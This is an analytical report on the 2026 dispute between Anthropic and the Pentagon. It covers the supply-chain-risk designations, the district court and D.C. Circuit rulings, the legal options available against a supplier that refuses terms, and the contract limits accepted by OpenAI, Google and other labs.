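The first losses came from agencies that had taken no part in the dispute. By early March, thirteen agencies besides the Pentagon had cut off Claude or begun to. GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on the day of Trump's order. State Department officials were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon kept using Claude during this time, although it had declared the product a danger to its systems.

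The orders also affected government contractors that had not refused the Pentagon anything. Law firms warned clients who worked for the Pentagon to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told the court about canceled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said that members might have to rebuild products that contained Claude. Some of Anthropic's investors raised similar worries, as did the hundred or more business customers who contacted the company.

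Lin's March 26 injunction suspended the measures she was reviewing after 27 days. It did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and in April the appeals court declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. As a result, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts and contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies could still use it, as could contractors in their other business.

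Removing Claude took longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had set, which ended on September 1. About a week later, Michael said that 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). About a tenth was therefore still running on Claude more than six months after Hegseth's announcement.

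The gain in public favor is harder to measure. The best sign of it among ordinary users is that Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store just after the break. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen sets of outside parties filed briefs for Anthropic and one filed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The rivals' employees matter most here because officials had feared that Amodei would win over engineers at other labs. The government cited Anthropic's growth in April and June as a sign that its reputation was intact, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force.

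### The Mythos dealings

Within six weeks of the ban, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest product. On April 7 the company announced plans to deploy Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it offered national security customers free help. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

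The administration's position was inconsistent. On May 1, Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" but said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*). In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were asking for the model while the White House gave them no guidance.

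The clearest exception was the NSA, which is part of the Department of War. According to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved continued supply to the agency. The intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also runs on older chips and was reportedly the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks.

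The government soon used a power unrelated to contracts. On June 12, Anthropic shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the administration placed export controls on them. Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government to it. The two sides resolved the matter by June 30. Because a security flaw set it off, the episode is poor evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic further. But it directly affected the company's commercial sales, and it could have happened even if Anthropic had never held a Pentagon contract.

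### The position in December 2026

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She set aside the designation she was reviewing and the ban on commercial dealings, and barred the government from enforcing its directives, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. A few days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made remarks about the company that seemed to contradict the Pentagon's position. Michael responded that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) took the exchange as a sign that the administration was not fully aligned.

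The appeals court then upheld the parallel designation on September 25, so the division between military and civilian work has remained much as it was in April. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) was published on November 20. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can go on excluding Claude.

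### The four acts of refusal in practice

Anthropic showed that a supplier can decline new terms. Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act but never did, and there is no evidence that anyone forced it to allow either use. Being a contractor changed the consequences of refusing, because the penalties extended to existing contracts, civilian agencies and other companies' purchases.

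Anthropic was able to exclude the two uses for about two years, but the Pentagon is not known to have wanted either one during that time, so the limits' survival until 2025 is weak evidence that they were strong. They failed once Hegseth wanted the same terms from every supplier. Michael's message of March 4 suggests that some restrictive wording may still have been possible, but without the text of that draft it is hard to tell how much of the limits would have survived.

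Anthropic never tried to stop a use of its models during the contract. It is only known to have asked a question, which Michael listed among his reasons for calling the company a threat. Selling to the Pentagon seems to have weakened the lab most in this respect, because it needed information to enforce its terms. Asking for that information counted against it, which gives other suppliers good reason to ask less.

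Anthropic's most conciliatory move was its offer to leave. Had the Pentagon accepted it on ordinary terms, the company would have helped with the handover and both sides would have been free to deal with others. Instead the government kept the service for months and tried to cut the company off from customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. One reason is that the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. Anthropic had been the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, as Metz (2026) noted in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*.

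That position gave Anthropic enough leverage over the Pentagon to keep Michael negotiating after the designation and to slow the removal. It also gave the Pentagon its security argument. Katsas and his colleague said the risk came from the "continued integration of Claude into the Department's information systems", and a model that had never been in those systems could not have posed that risk. Anthropic's leverage did not last. By May, when Michael said that depending on a single AI supplier had been irresponsible, the department had signed with several others.

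Officials came back to Anthropic in April because it had a new model they could not get elsewhere, and its old contracts played little part in their decision. A lab that had never sold to the Pentagon could have had the same bargaining power with most agencies. That would have been harder at the NSA, where a new supplier would first have needed the clearance that took Anthropic 18 months to get.

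## What the law lets the government do to a supplier that refuses

Trump and Hegseth responded to Anthropic's refusal with several measures at once, and the courts have since struck down most of them and upheld one. US law gives officials a range of responses to a supplier that refuses their terms. The mildest need almost no justification. The harsher ones require findings about the supplier's conduct, its products or the country's defense needs, and some can be used against companies that have never signed a government contract.

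### Not buying, or ending a contract

An agency that dislikes a lab's terms can buy from someone else. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private business, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Ordinary procurement rules require competition, and a bidder can protest that a requirement exceeds what the agency needs, but reviewers usually accept the military's account of its needs. A lab that refuses an "any lawful use" clause can therefore expect the agency to lawfully buy elsewhere. Even Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most points, noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor.

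Ending an existing contract is almost as easy. Most federal contracts let the government terminate them "for convenience", meaning whenever that suits its interests, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier is paid for the work it has done, plus a reasonable profit on that work, but cannot claim the profit it expected from the rest. To win in court, it generally has to prove that officials acted in bad faith or clearly abused their discretion. Lawfare, a national security law website, argued that the government needed no extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor such as Anthropic.

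The First Amendment limits this freedom. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a trash hauler who criticized the county board. The Supreme Court ruled that the government may not end a contract in retaliation for speech on public matters, although judges must weigh that speech against the government's interests as a customer. The justices left open whether a bidder with no existing contract has the same protection, so an established supplier has clearer protection than a newcomer. The government has not fully accepted the limit. When Lin asked its lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unlawful, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

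### Debarment

Debarment shuts a company out of federal contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. An official must first give the company notice and a chance to respond, and must find misconduct such as fraud, a serious breach of contract or a lack of business integrity. Officials may debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company. They can also debar a company that has never won a federal contract but might reasonably be expected to bid for one. Declining a contract term is not a listed ground, but the list ends with a catch-all for other serious causes, which an official might try to stretch to cover a refusal.

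Prime contractors may not normally give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but they can still buy its off-the-shelf commercial products. A lab's standard model might qualify for that exception, while a special version for national security customers probably would not.

Lin found that the February announcements in effect debarred Anthropic from every agency, permanently and without any of these steps. She also asked why the Pentagon had not relied on ordinary procurement powers. The government replied that those powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But Michael did not give that reason in his memorandum, and the debarment rules already cover subcontractors.

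### Two supply chain laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, in letters he signed on the same day, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks through malware on a USB drive. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. To do so, he must identify a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

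The secretary must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business. An early analysis on the legal site Just Security called it highly unlikely that Hegseth could meet the requirements, because the talks had broken down over terms of use.

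If the secretary limits disclosure of a Section 3252 decision, the statute appears to bar court review. Lawfare argued that the bar may cover only the choice to keep the finding secret, and that Anthropic could go to court in other ways. In Anthropic's case the government filed its whole record publicly, but the scope of the bar could matter to a lab that the Pentagon excludes without announcing it.

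The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018, and agency heads across the government can use it. Its wording is close to Section 3252's, with two important differences. The risk can come from "any person" rather than "an adversary", and the list of forbidden acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert". The law lets an agency head bar a supplier from both direct contracts with the agency and subcontracts on the agency's work. The supplier is normally entitled to notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency head can postpone both for an urgent national security reason. Only the D.C. Circuit can review the decision.

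### The two rulings of 2026

Lin reviewed the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under Section 4713.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Motive | Covert, hostile intent | None needed |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
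| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | A later one was enough |
| Less drastic measures | Hegseth never showed that he had considered any | A clean break was justified |
| Result | Designation and commercial ban set aside | Exclusion stands |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read Section 3252 as aimed at hidden sabotage. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on certain terms. The Pentagon's remaining fear was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude, but many software vendors could tamper with their products through an update. She reasoned that if the secretary could designate any supplier he found hard to trust, the legal requirement that exclusion be "necessary" would have no force.

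Judges Katsas and Rao, the majority in the D.C. Circuit, started from dictionary definitions. According to CCIA, they took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, so on these definitions it manipulates the product to deny some of its functions. According to Bot Mutiny's blog report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot reach a model after delivery, but this did not help its case, because the Pentagon will need new versions and the company shapes each of them.

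Under this reasoning, a lab gives the government a better legal ground for excluding it by training its red lines into the model than by writing them into a usage policy it cannot enforce, because the training changes the model's functions and the policy does not. Trained refusals are also the most effective limits, since they hold even on a classified network.

The two readings can coexist because they concern different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the narrower one. But winning under Section 3252 helps a supplier much less if the Pentagon can reach the same result under Section 4713.

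The two courts do conflict on whether Anthropic's speech caused the government's measures, though both accepted that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy and that the measures were serious. Lin pointed to Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and to Michael's complaints about the company's conduct in the press. She then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It could not, partly because it had argued in its own filings that Anthropic might tamper with a future model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

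In an extract from his opinion published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas notes that the Pentagon gave Anthropic the 2025 agreement even though the company had argued for limits since its founding. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas treated Hegseth's insults as incidental to a complaint about a contract.

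In his ultimatum, Hegseth asked only for the contract term, which supports Katsas's view. But the Michael memorandum, the Pentagon's main statement of its reasons in both cases, listed Anthropic's behavior in the press among the grounds. It is hard to see why the Pentagon would have included that if it had played no part in the decision. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a lab may argue publicly for any limit, but it loses that protection when it insists on the limit in a contract.

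Judge Lin held that the government had to hear from Anthropic before issuing the designation, because the designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. An earlier hearing might well have mattered, since the main concern in the memorandum, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, was a mistake the company could have corrected. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the need to move quickly justified acting first. It also thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on March 19, considered the response and refused on June 3 to change its decision.

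That conclusion is in tension with the same court's August 18 decision in a case brought by Hesai. The D.C. Circuit held that a company was entitled to notice before the Pentagon labeled it a "Chinese military company," unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Judge Henderson argued that it covers only intentional subversion by deceptive means. She thought the law's legislative history supported this reading. She concluded that Section 4713 does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Because she thought Hegseth had acted without legal authority, she did not need to decide whether he had punished speech.

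On her reading, a lab that openly states its limits and keeps to them is not a supply chain risk, but a lab that secretly trained a model to fail at a task the lab had agreed to perform still could be. The majority's best answer is that, in practice, an officer whose system declines an order has the same problem whether or not the supplier was honest. But unlike a deceived buyer, one who knows about a limit in advance can choose another product.

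Anthropic's October 13 petition asks the full court to adopt something close to Henderson's view. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority's definition gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he postponed notice based on one conclusory sentence, that an American supplier now gets less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations, and that the majority overlooked evidence of retaliation in the department's own words. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind weigh against the majority's reliance on a dictionary.

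The petition was still pending when Morse wrote in November. A rehearing would also affect the California litigation, because both sides had agreed to pause the government's Ninth Circuit appeal of Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The measures described so far all remove a supplier, whereas the Defense Production Act can force one to work for the government. It lets the president require any person he finds capable of the work to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defense, and to perform it ahead of other customers' orders. The supplier does not have to be a contractor already. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance. The fine is trivial for a large lab, but defying a court order could cost far more,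 as Yahoo learned when it resisted surveillance orders. The government can use these powers only while they are in force, and Congress has to renew the Act's main powers every few years.

Presidents have applied the Act to AI labs, though only to obtain information. In October 2023, President Biden used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, whether or not they sold to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No court has decided whether the Act could force a lab to supply a model without its limits, and the answer probably depends on what the government demanded.

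The government would have its strongest case if it ordered the model a lab already supplies, under a contract without the usage restrictions. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were only in the contract, so the company could have filled such an order without building or changing anything. The lab's best defense is in the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A lab could argue that a red line it has applied to every customer is such a term. The government could reply that the phrase concerns commercial matters such as price and payment, and that if a lab has relaxed other restrictions for favored agencies, it has no regular terms on use. Anthropic had made many such exceptions, but never for its two red lines.

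An order to retrain a model so that it no longer refuses would be much harder to defend. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a lab that has never made an unrestricted version could invoke that rule. When the government wants industry to create a new product or capacity, the Act lets it offer loans and purchase commitments, which companies can decline. A lab would also argue that shaping a model's values is expression that the First Amendment prevents the government from dictating.

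Forcing a supplier to comply also has a practical weakness. The Pentagon justified excluding Anthropic by saying it feared the company might build its own moral judgments into the next version of Claude. If the government ordered Anthropic to produce that version, the Pentagon would be relying on the same company, which would then be working against its will.

### How much a contract adds to the exposure

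A lab's exposure depends more on how widely government systems use its model than on whether it holds a federal contract. The table compares a lab that has never sold to the government, one that sells only through intermediaries, and one whose model the military uses every day.

| Measure | Never sold | Sells only through partners | Embedded in military systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency stops buying | Loses nothing it had | Loses sales, with no federal contract of its own | Loses the contract |
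| Termination for convenience | Nothing to terminate | The partner collects the settlement | Gets paid for finished work |
| Debarment | Needs misconduct and a likely bid | Needs misconduct; blocks most large subcontracts | Needs misconduct; blocks new contracts |
| Section 3252 | Hard to justify | Can reach products inside national security systems | Lin rejected it for an open dispute over terms |
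| Section 4713 | Hard to justify | Can bar subcontracts | Upheld against Anthropic |
| Defense Production Act | Possible, but the lab may not supply what officials want | Possible, and a product exists | Possible, and officials have already tested the product |

Neither supply chain law requires the target to be a contractor already. A secretary could in principle exclude a lab before its first sale, but would have trouble showing that the exclusion was necessary to protect systems that did not contain the lab's model. The risk the D.C. Circuit accepted in Anthropic's case included contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon systems, so the court's reasoning also fits a lab that sells only through partners.

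A lab that sells through partners may have the worst legal position of the three. Its model is inside government systems, so the government can call it a risk. But the lab has no contract with the government, so it may never have spoken to the officials who object to its terms, and when an agency ends a partner's contract, the lab can usually claim only against the partner.

Direct contractors gain some protection in court. *Umbehr* covers the speech of existing suppliers more clearly than that of bidders. When Lin found that the government had to hear Anthropic before acting against it, she gave weight to the company's "significant federal contracting business" and suggested that due process might not protect a hostile company with little federal work in the same way. Contracts can also weaken a supplier's position, because judges allow the government more latitude over speech when it acts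 as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin refused to apply that looser standard because Trump and Hegseth had done far more than end a contract, but she added that Anthropic would have won under it too.

Selling to the government exposes a lab to more pressure. It adds little to the risk of losing future sales, which any lab faces, but much more to the risk of being excluded from other companies' government work. A lab with no government contracts can still face a Defense Production Act order or ordinary regulation, such as the export controls that affected Anthropic's commercial models in June.

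### Fear among other contractors

The harsher measures can affect how other suppliers behave even if officials never use them again. In the California case, trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process". In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. In the D.C. Circuit, TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the designation imposed heavy compliance burdens on companies with no part in the dispute and threatened their freedom of speech.

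The associations wrote to support Anthropic, so they had reason to stress the harm. Suppliers can also be afraid without changing their behavior, and none of this evidence identifies one that dropped a restriction because of what happened to Anthropic. The evidence still deserves some weight because CCIA, which joined the brief, represents Google among others, and Google competes with Anthropic for Pentagon work, although it is also an investor in Anthropic.

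The evidence is clearer that contractors have become wary of Anthropic itself. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using its products entirely. The Section 4713 exclusion does not require that, because it covers only work for the Pentagon. But a company that uses Claude in both military and civilian work may find it cheaper to drop the model altogether than to prove that its Pentagon work no longer uses it. A lawful exclusion can therefore produce part of the commercial boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

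Henderson was more concerned about the labs that would replace Anthropic. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Any lab negotiating with the Pentagon can read the opinion and see what Anthropic lost, so labs can face this pressure even if the government doesn't intend it.

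## What the other labs agreed to, and what their red lines still bind

By the time the courts ruled on Anthropic's exclusion, its main rivals, xAI, OpenAI and Google, had each accepted a version of the "any lawful use" terms it refused. xAI agreed to put Grok on classified networks in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum. OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026, the day he announced the supply chain designation, and Google followed in April. Yet OpenAI and Google also say they oppose autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, much as Anthropic does.

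How far these objections bind the Pentagon depends on contract wording that is mostly secret. The department favors "other transaction agreements" for its AI work. Poulson explains that these fall outside the main federal procurement regulation and so are exempt from disclosure in the government's public spending database. OpenAI has published several paragraphs of its agreement, but outsiders know Google's terms mainly from a leak.

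### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions" such as a social credit system. The contract text printed below them first lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", then sets limits. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the main difference is that Anthropic wanted the two uses it objected to banned whether or not the government considered them legal.

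| Limit in the published text | What it forbids beyond existing law and policy | If the law or policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Nothing | The limit changes with it |
| No other high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require a human's approval | Nothing | The limit changes with it |
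| Testing of AI in autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023 | Nothing | The 2023 standard may still apply |
| Intelligence work must follow the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and Pentagon directives | Nothing | Disputed |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Little, since almost any constraint might satisfy it | Disputed |
| No domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it | Nothing | The limit changes with it |
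| Added March 2: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Unclear | Disputed |
| Added March 2: no deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data | Some uses of purchased data | Probably holds |

A clause that only repeats the law has some value to OpenAI. If an agency used the model for an illegal search, it would also breach the contract, giving OpenAI its own complaint. OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. Ordinary defense procurement rules usually require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, but other transaction agreements are outside those rules, so OpenAI's freedom to leave depends on terms it has not published.

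The limit on autonomous weapons adds the least. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not clearly define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires. A department lawyer could argue that a commander exercises enough judgment by deciding to launch the weapon. If that is right, policy does not require human control, and the clause, which applies only where human control is required, would restrict nothing. OpenAI's public red line contains no such condition.

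OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and weapons "as they exist today", so a later change would not widen what the Pentagon may do. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reported in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected this reading. He thought OpenAI had a case only for Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by date. It cites the other authorities without dates, or as "applicable" law and directives, which more naturally means whatever applies when an official uses the system.

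On June 5, fourteen weeks after OpenAI signed, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If the new version is looser, OpenAI can argue that the department must still test weapons to the 2023 standard. But the limit on what the weapons may do refers only to "Department policy", with no date, so it would loosen along with the directive. OpenAI had some warning, because Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" had implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

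### The March 2 additions

Three days after signing, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences that ban the use of commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. These sentences are the strongest part of the published text. The Pentagon regularly buys large datasets of this kind, and the law allows intelligence agencies to analyze them. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel quoted by thezvi, considered the ban new and needed, provided that the department applied it in good faith.

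Carson then described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer could get around it. The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications with a device. Under that definition, analyzing location records that an agency has bought is not surveillance. The words "tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but both suggest following someone over time. If an analyst asked a model to list everyone whose phone was at a political rally one afternoon, the lawyer would call that a single search, and so neither tracking nor monitoring. Asking about the same people every week would be much harder to defend.

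The second sentence states only what "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit, which is arguably weaker than a plain prohibition. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for data on Americans that an agency gathers while pursuing a foreign target. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

Carson did not predict that the department would read the text this way, and thezvi considered the additions a clear improvement, partly because they record what both sides intended. With the other clauses, the additions make OpenAI's red line on surveillance somewhat stricter than the law. Its red line on weapons is no stricter than Pentagon policy, as far as the published contract shows.

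OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. It is unclear whether the contract includes this. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not released the language, and Katrina Mulligan, who spoke for the company about the deal, told one critic that she was not "obligated to share contract language". According to OpenAI's website, serving those agencies would take a new agreement, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would take a "follow-on modification" of the existing one, which sounds like a smaller step. Mulligan also said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, so the exclusion is better understood as a postponement than as a red line.

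### OpenAI's reply: several layers

In response to doubts about its clauses, OpenAI says that it does not rely on the contract alone. The models run only in the cloud, on a system whose filters and monitors OpenAI operates and can update. Engineers with security clearances work alongside officials, and safety researchers with clearances can follow how the models are used. A filter might therefore block an analyst's request for the names of people at a rally before any lawyer had to interpret the word "tracking".

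The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement does not cover. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought this made no difference, since the model would run in the cloud anyway. A model in a data center could still pick targets and send them to a weapon over a communications link.

Whether OpenAI may use filters to block a lawful request depends on its contract. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. But thezvi reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the wording because they believed that, under an "all lawful use" contract, a supplier could not legally build filters to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. If they were right, OpenAI's filters can only enforce limits that are in the contract, and the March 2 additions matter mostly because they justify a filter for surveillance.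 If they were wrong, OpenAI has more power to refuse than the limits written into its contract give it.

The Intercept obtained the contract papers by suing the government. Biddle found that the February 27 amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which may contain the answer, but the government redacted all of it. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. That is weak evidence of a difference, because The Intercept was still waiting for the agreements that cover those companies' classified work. The amendment also has OpenAI's engineers help officials put the system to use, including in combatant commands, so the people OpenAI presents as a safeguard are also there to make the product succeed.

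Another document suggests the Pentagon wanted the model itself to refuse less often. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, described a version of the contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those released was marked as a draft. If OpenAI's account is right, OpenAI is a rare example of an AI lab privately refusing a Pentagon term and keeping the contract. But OpenAI was negotiating the wording of one clause, while Anthropic was resisting a policy that Hegseth had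 ordered for every supplier.

### Google's terms

Google extended its Pentagon contract in late April to cover classified work. The company confirmed the deal but not its text, and most of what outsiders know comes from one unnamed source quoted by The Information. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), that source said the agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites its own unnamed source for the agreement on lawful use, and The Information for the requirement that Google adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

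Google's limits are weaker than OpenAI's. Under the contract, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the system "should not" serve for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons, unless people exercise "appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts normally impose a duty with "shall" or "will", so "should not" reads as advice. The condition about human oversight weakens the limits further because, read literally, it covers surveillance as well as weapons. The advice would then not apply to a mass surveillance program with a human supervisor.

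Google's public position has the same form. Its spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for either purpose "without appropriate human oversight". A strict red line has no such exception, so Google's position is closer to a preference about how the government does these things.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's deal had none. As he read the terms, Google had to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful uses, but he found no such requirement in OpenAI's text. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other parts might undercut its assurances. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, similarly described the limits in Google's deal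 as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and it is unclear whether he had read the contract.

### The other companies

When the Pentagon announced its eight classified-network agreements on May 1, it published no contract terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

| Company | Permitted use | Known limits | Where the information comes from |
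|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | The clauses above; says it controls its own filters | Part of the contract, published by the company |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not" wording; no veto; adjusts filters on request | Unnamed sources; Google confirmed that a deal exists |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | All lawful use | None | Press reports and the Pentagon's announcement |
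| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Similar to the above | None | Press reports and the Pentagon's announcement |
| Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | None | The Pentagon's announcement |

A blank entry under limits means only that nobody has made a limit public. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic.

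The March 2 additions are a reason to ask that second question. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon's last demand of Anthropic was permission to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Three days after Anthropic's talks collapsed, the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI to restrict the use of commercially acquired data. Two days later, Michael sent Amodei his new draft. The Pentagon may have been willing to accept from a cooperative supplier, under an "all lawful purposes" term, a limit it would not accept from one resisting in public. It may also have been confident that its lawyers could read the limit narrowly.

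### How rivals weaken a lab's refusal

The Pentagon presented the May agreements as a way to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a supplier it cannot easily replace. Any large buyer has good reasons to avoid this, since a sole supplier can raise its prices, go bankrupt or suffer a security breach. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for the buyer to do without one that refuses. Warren quoted a New York Times report that officials "hope the new deals will push Anthropic to drop its reservations", and concluded that the department was using the other suppliers to pressure the company.

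Of the eight companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon, only OpenAI, Google and xAI offered real substitutes for Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly run the clouds that host other companies' models, Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July. Even with three substitutes, the department took more than six months to move most of its classified AI work off Claude. The policy therefore weakened Anthropic's position gradually. It would weaken a future refusal faster, because the other suppliers' models would already be on the network.

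OpenAI and Google both claimed roughly the same red lines as Anthropic, so the labs could have responded with the kind of coalition that Emerson described. But thezvi reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with Anthropic, so the two companies never did so while the Pentagon negotiated with both.

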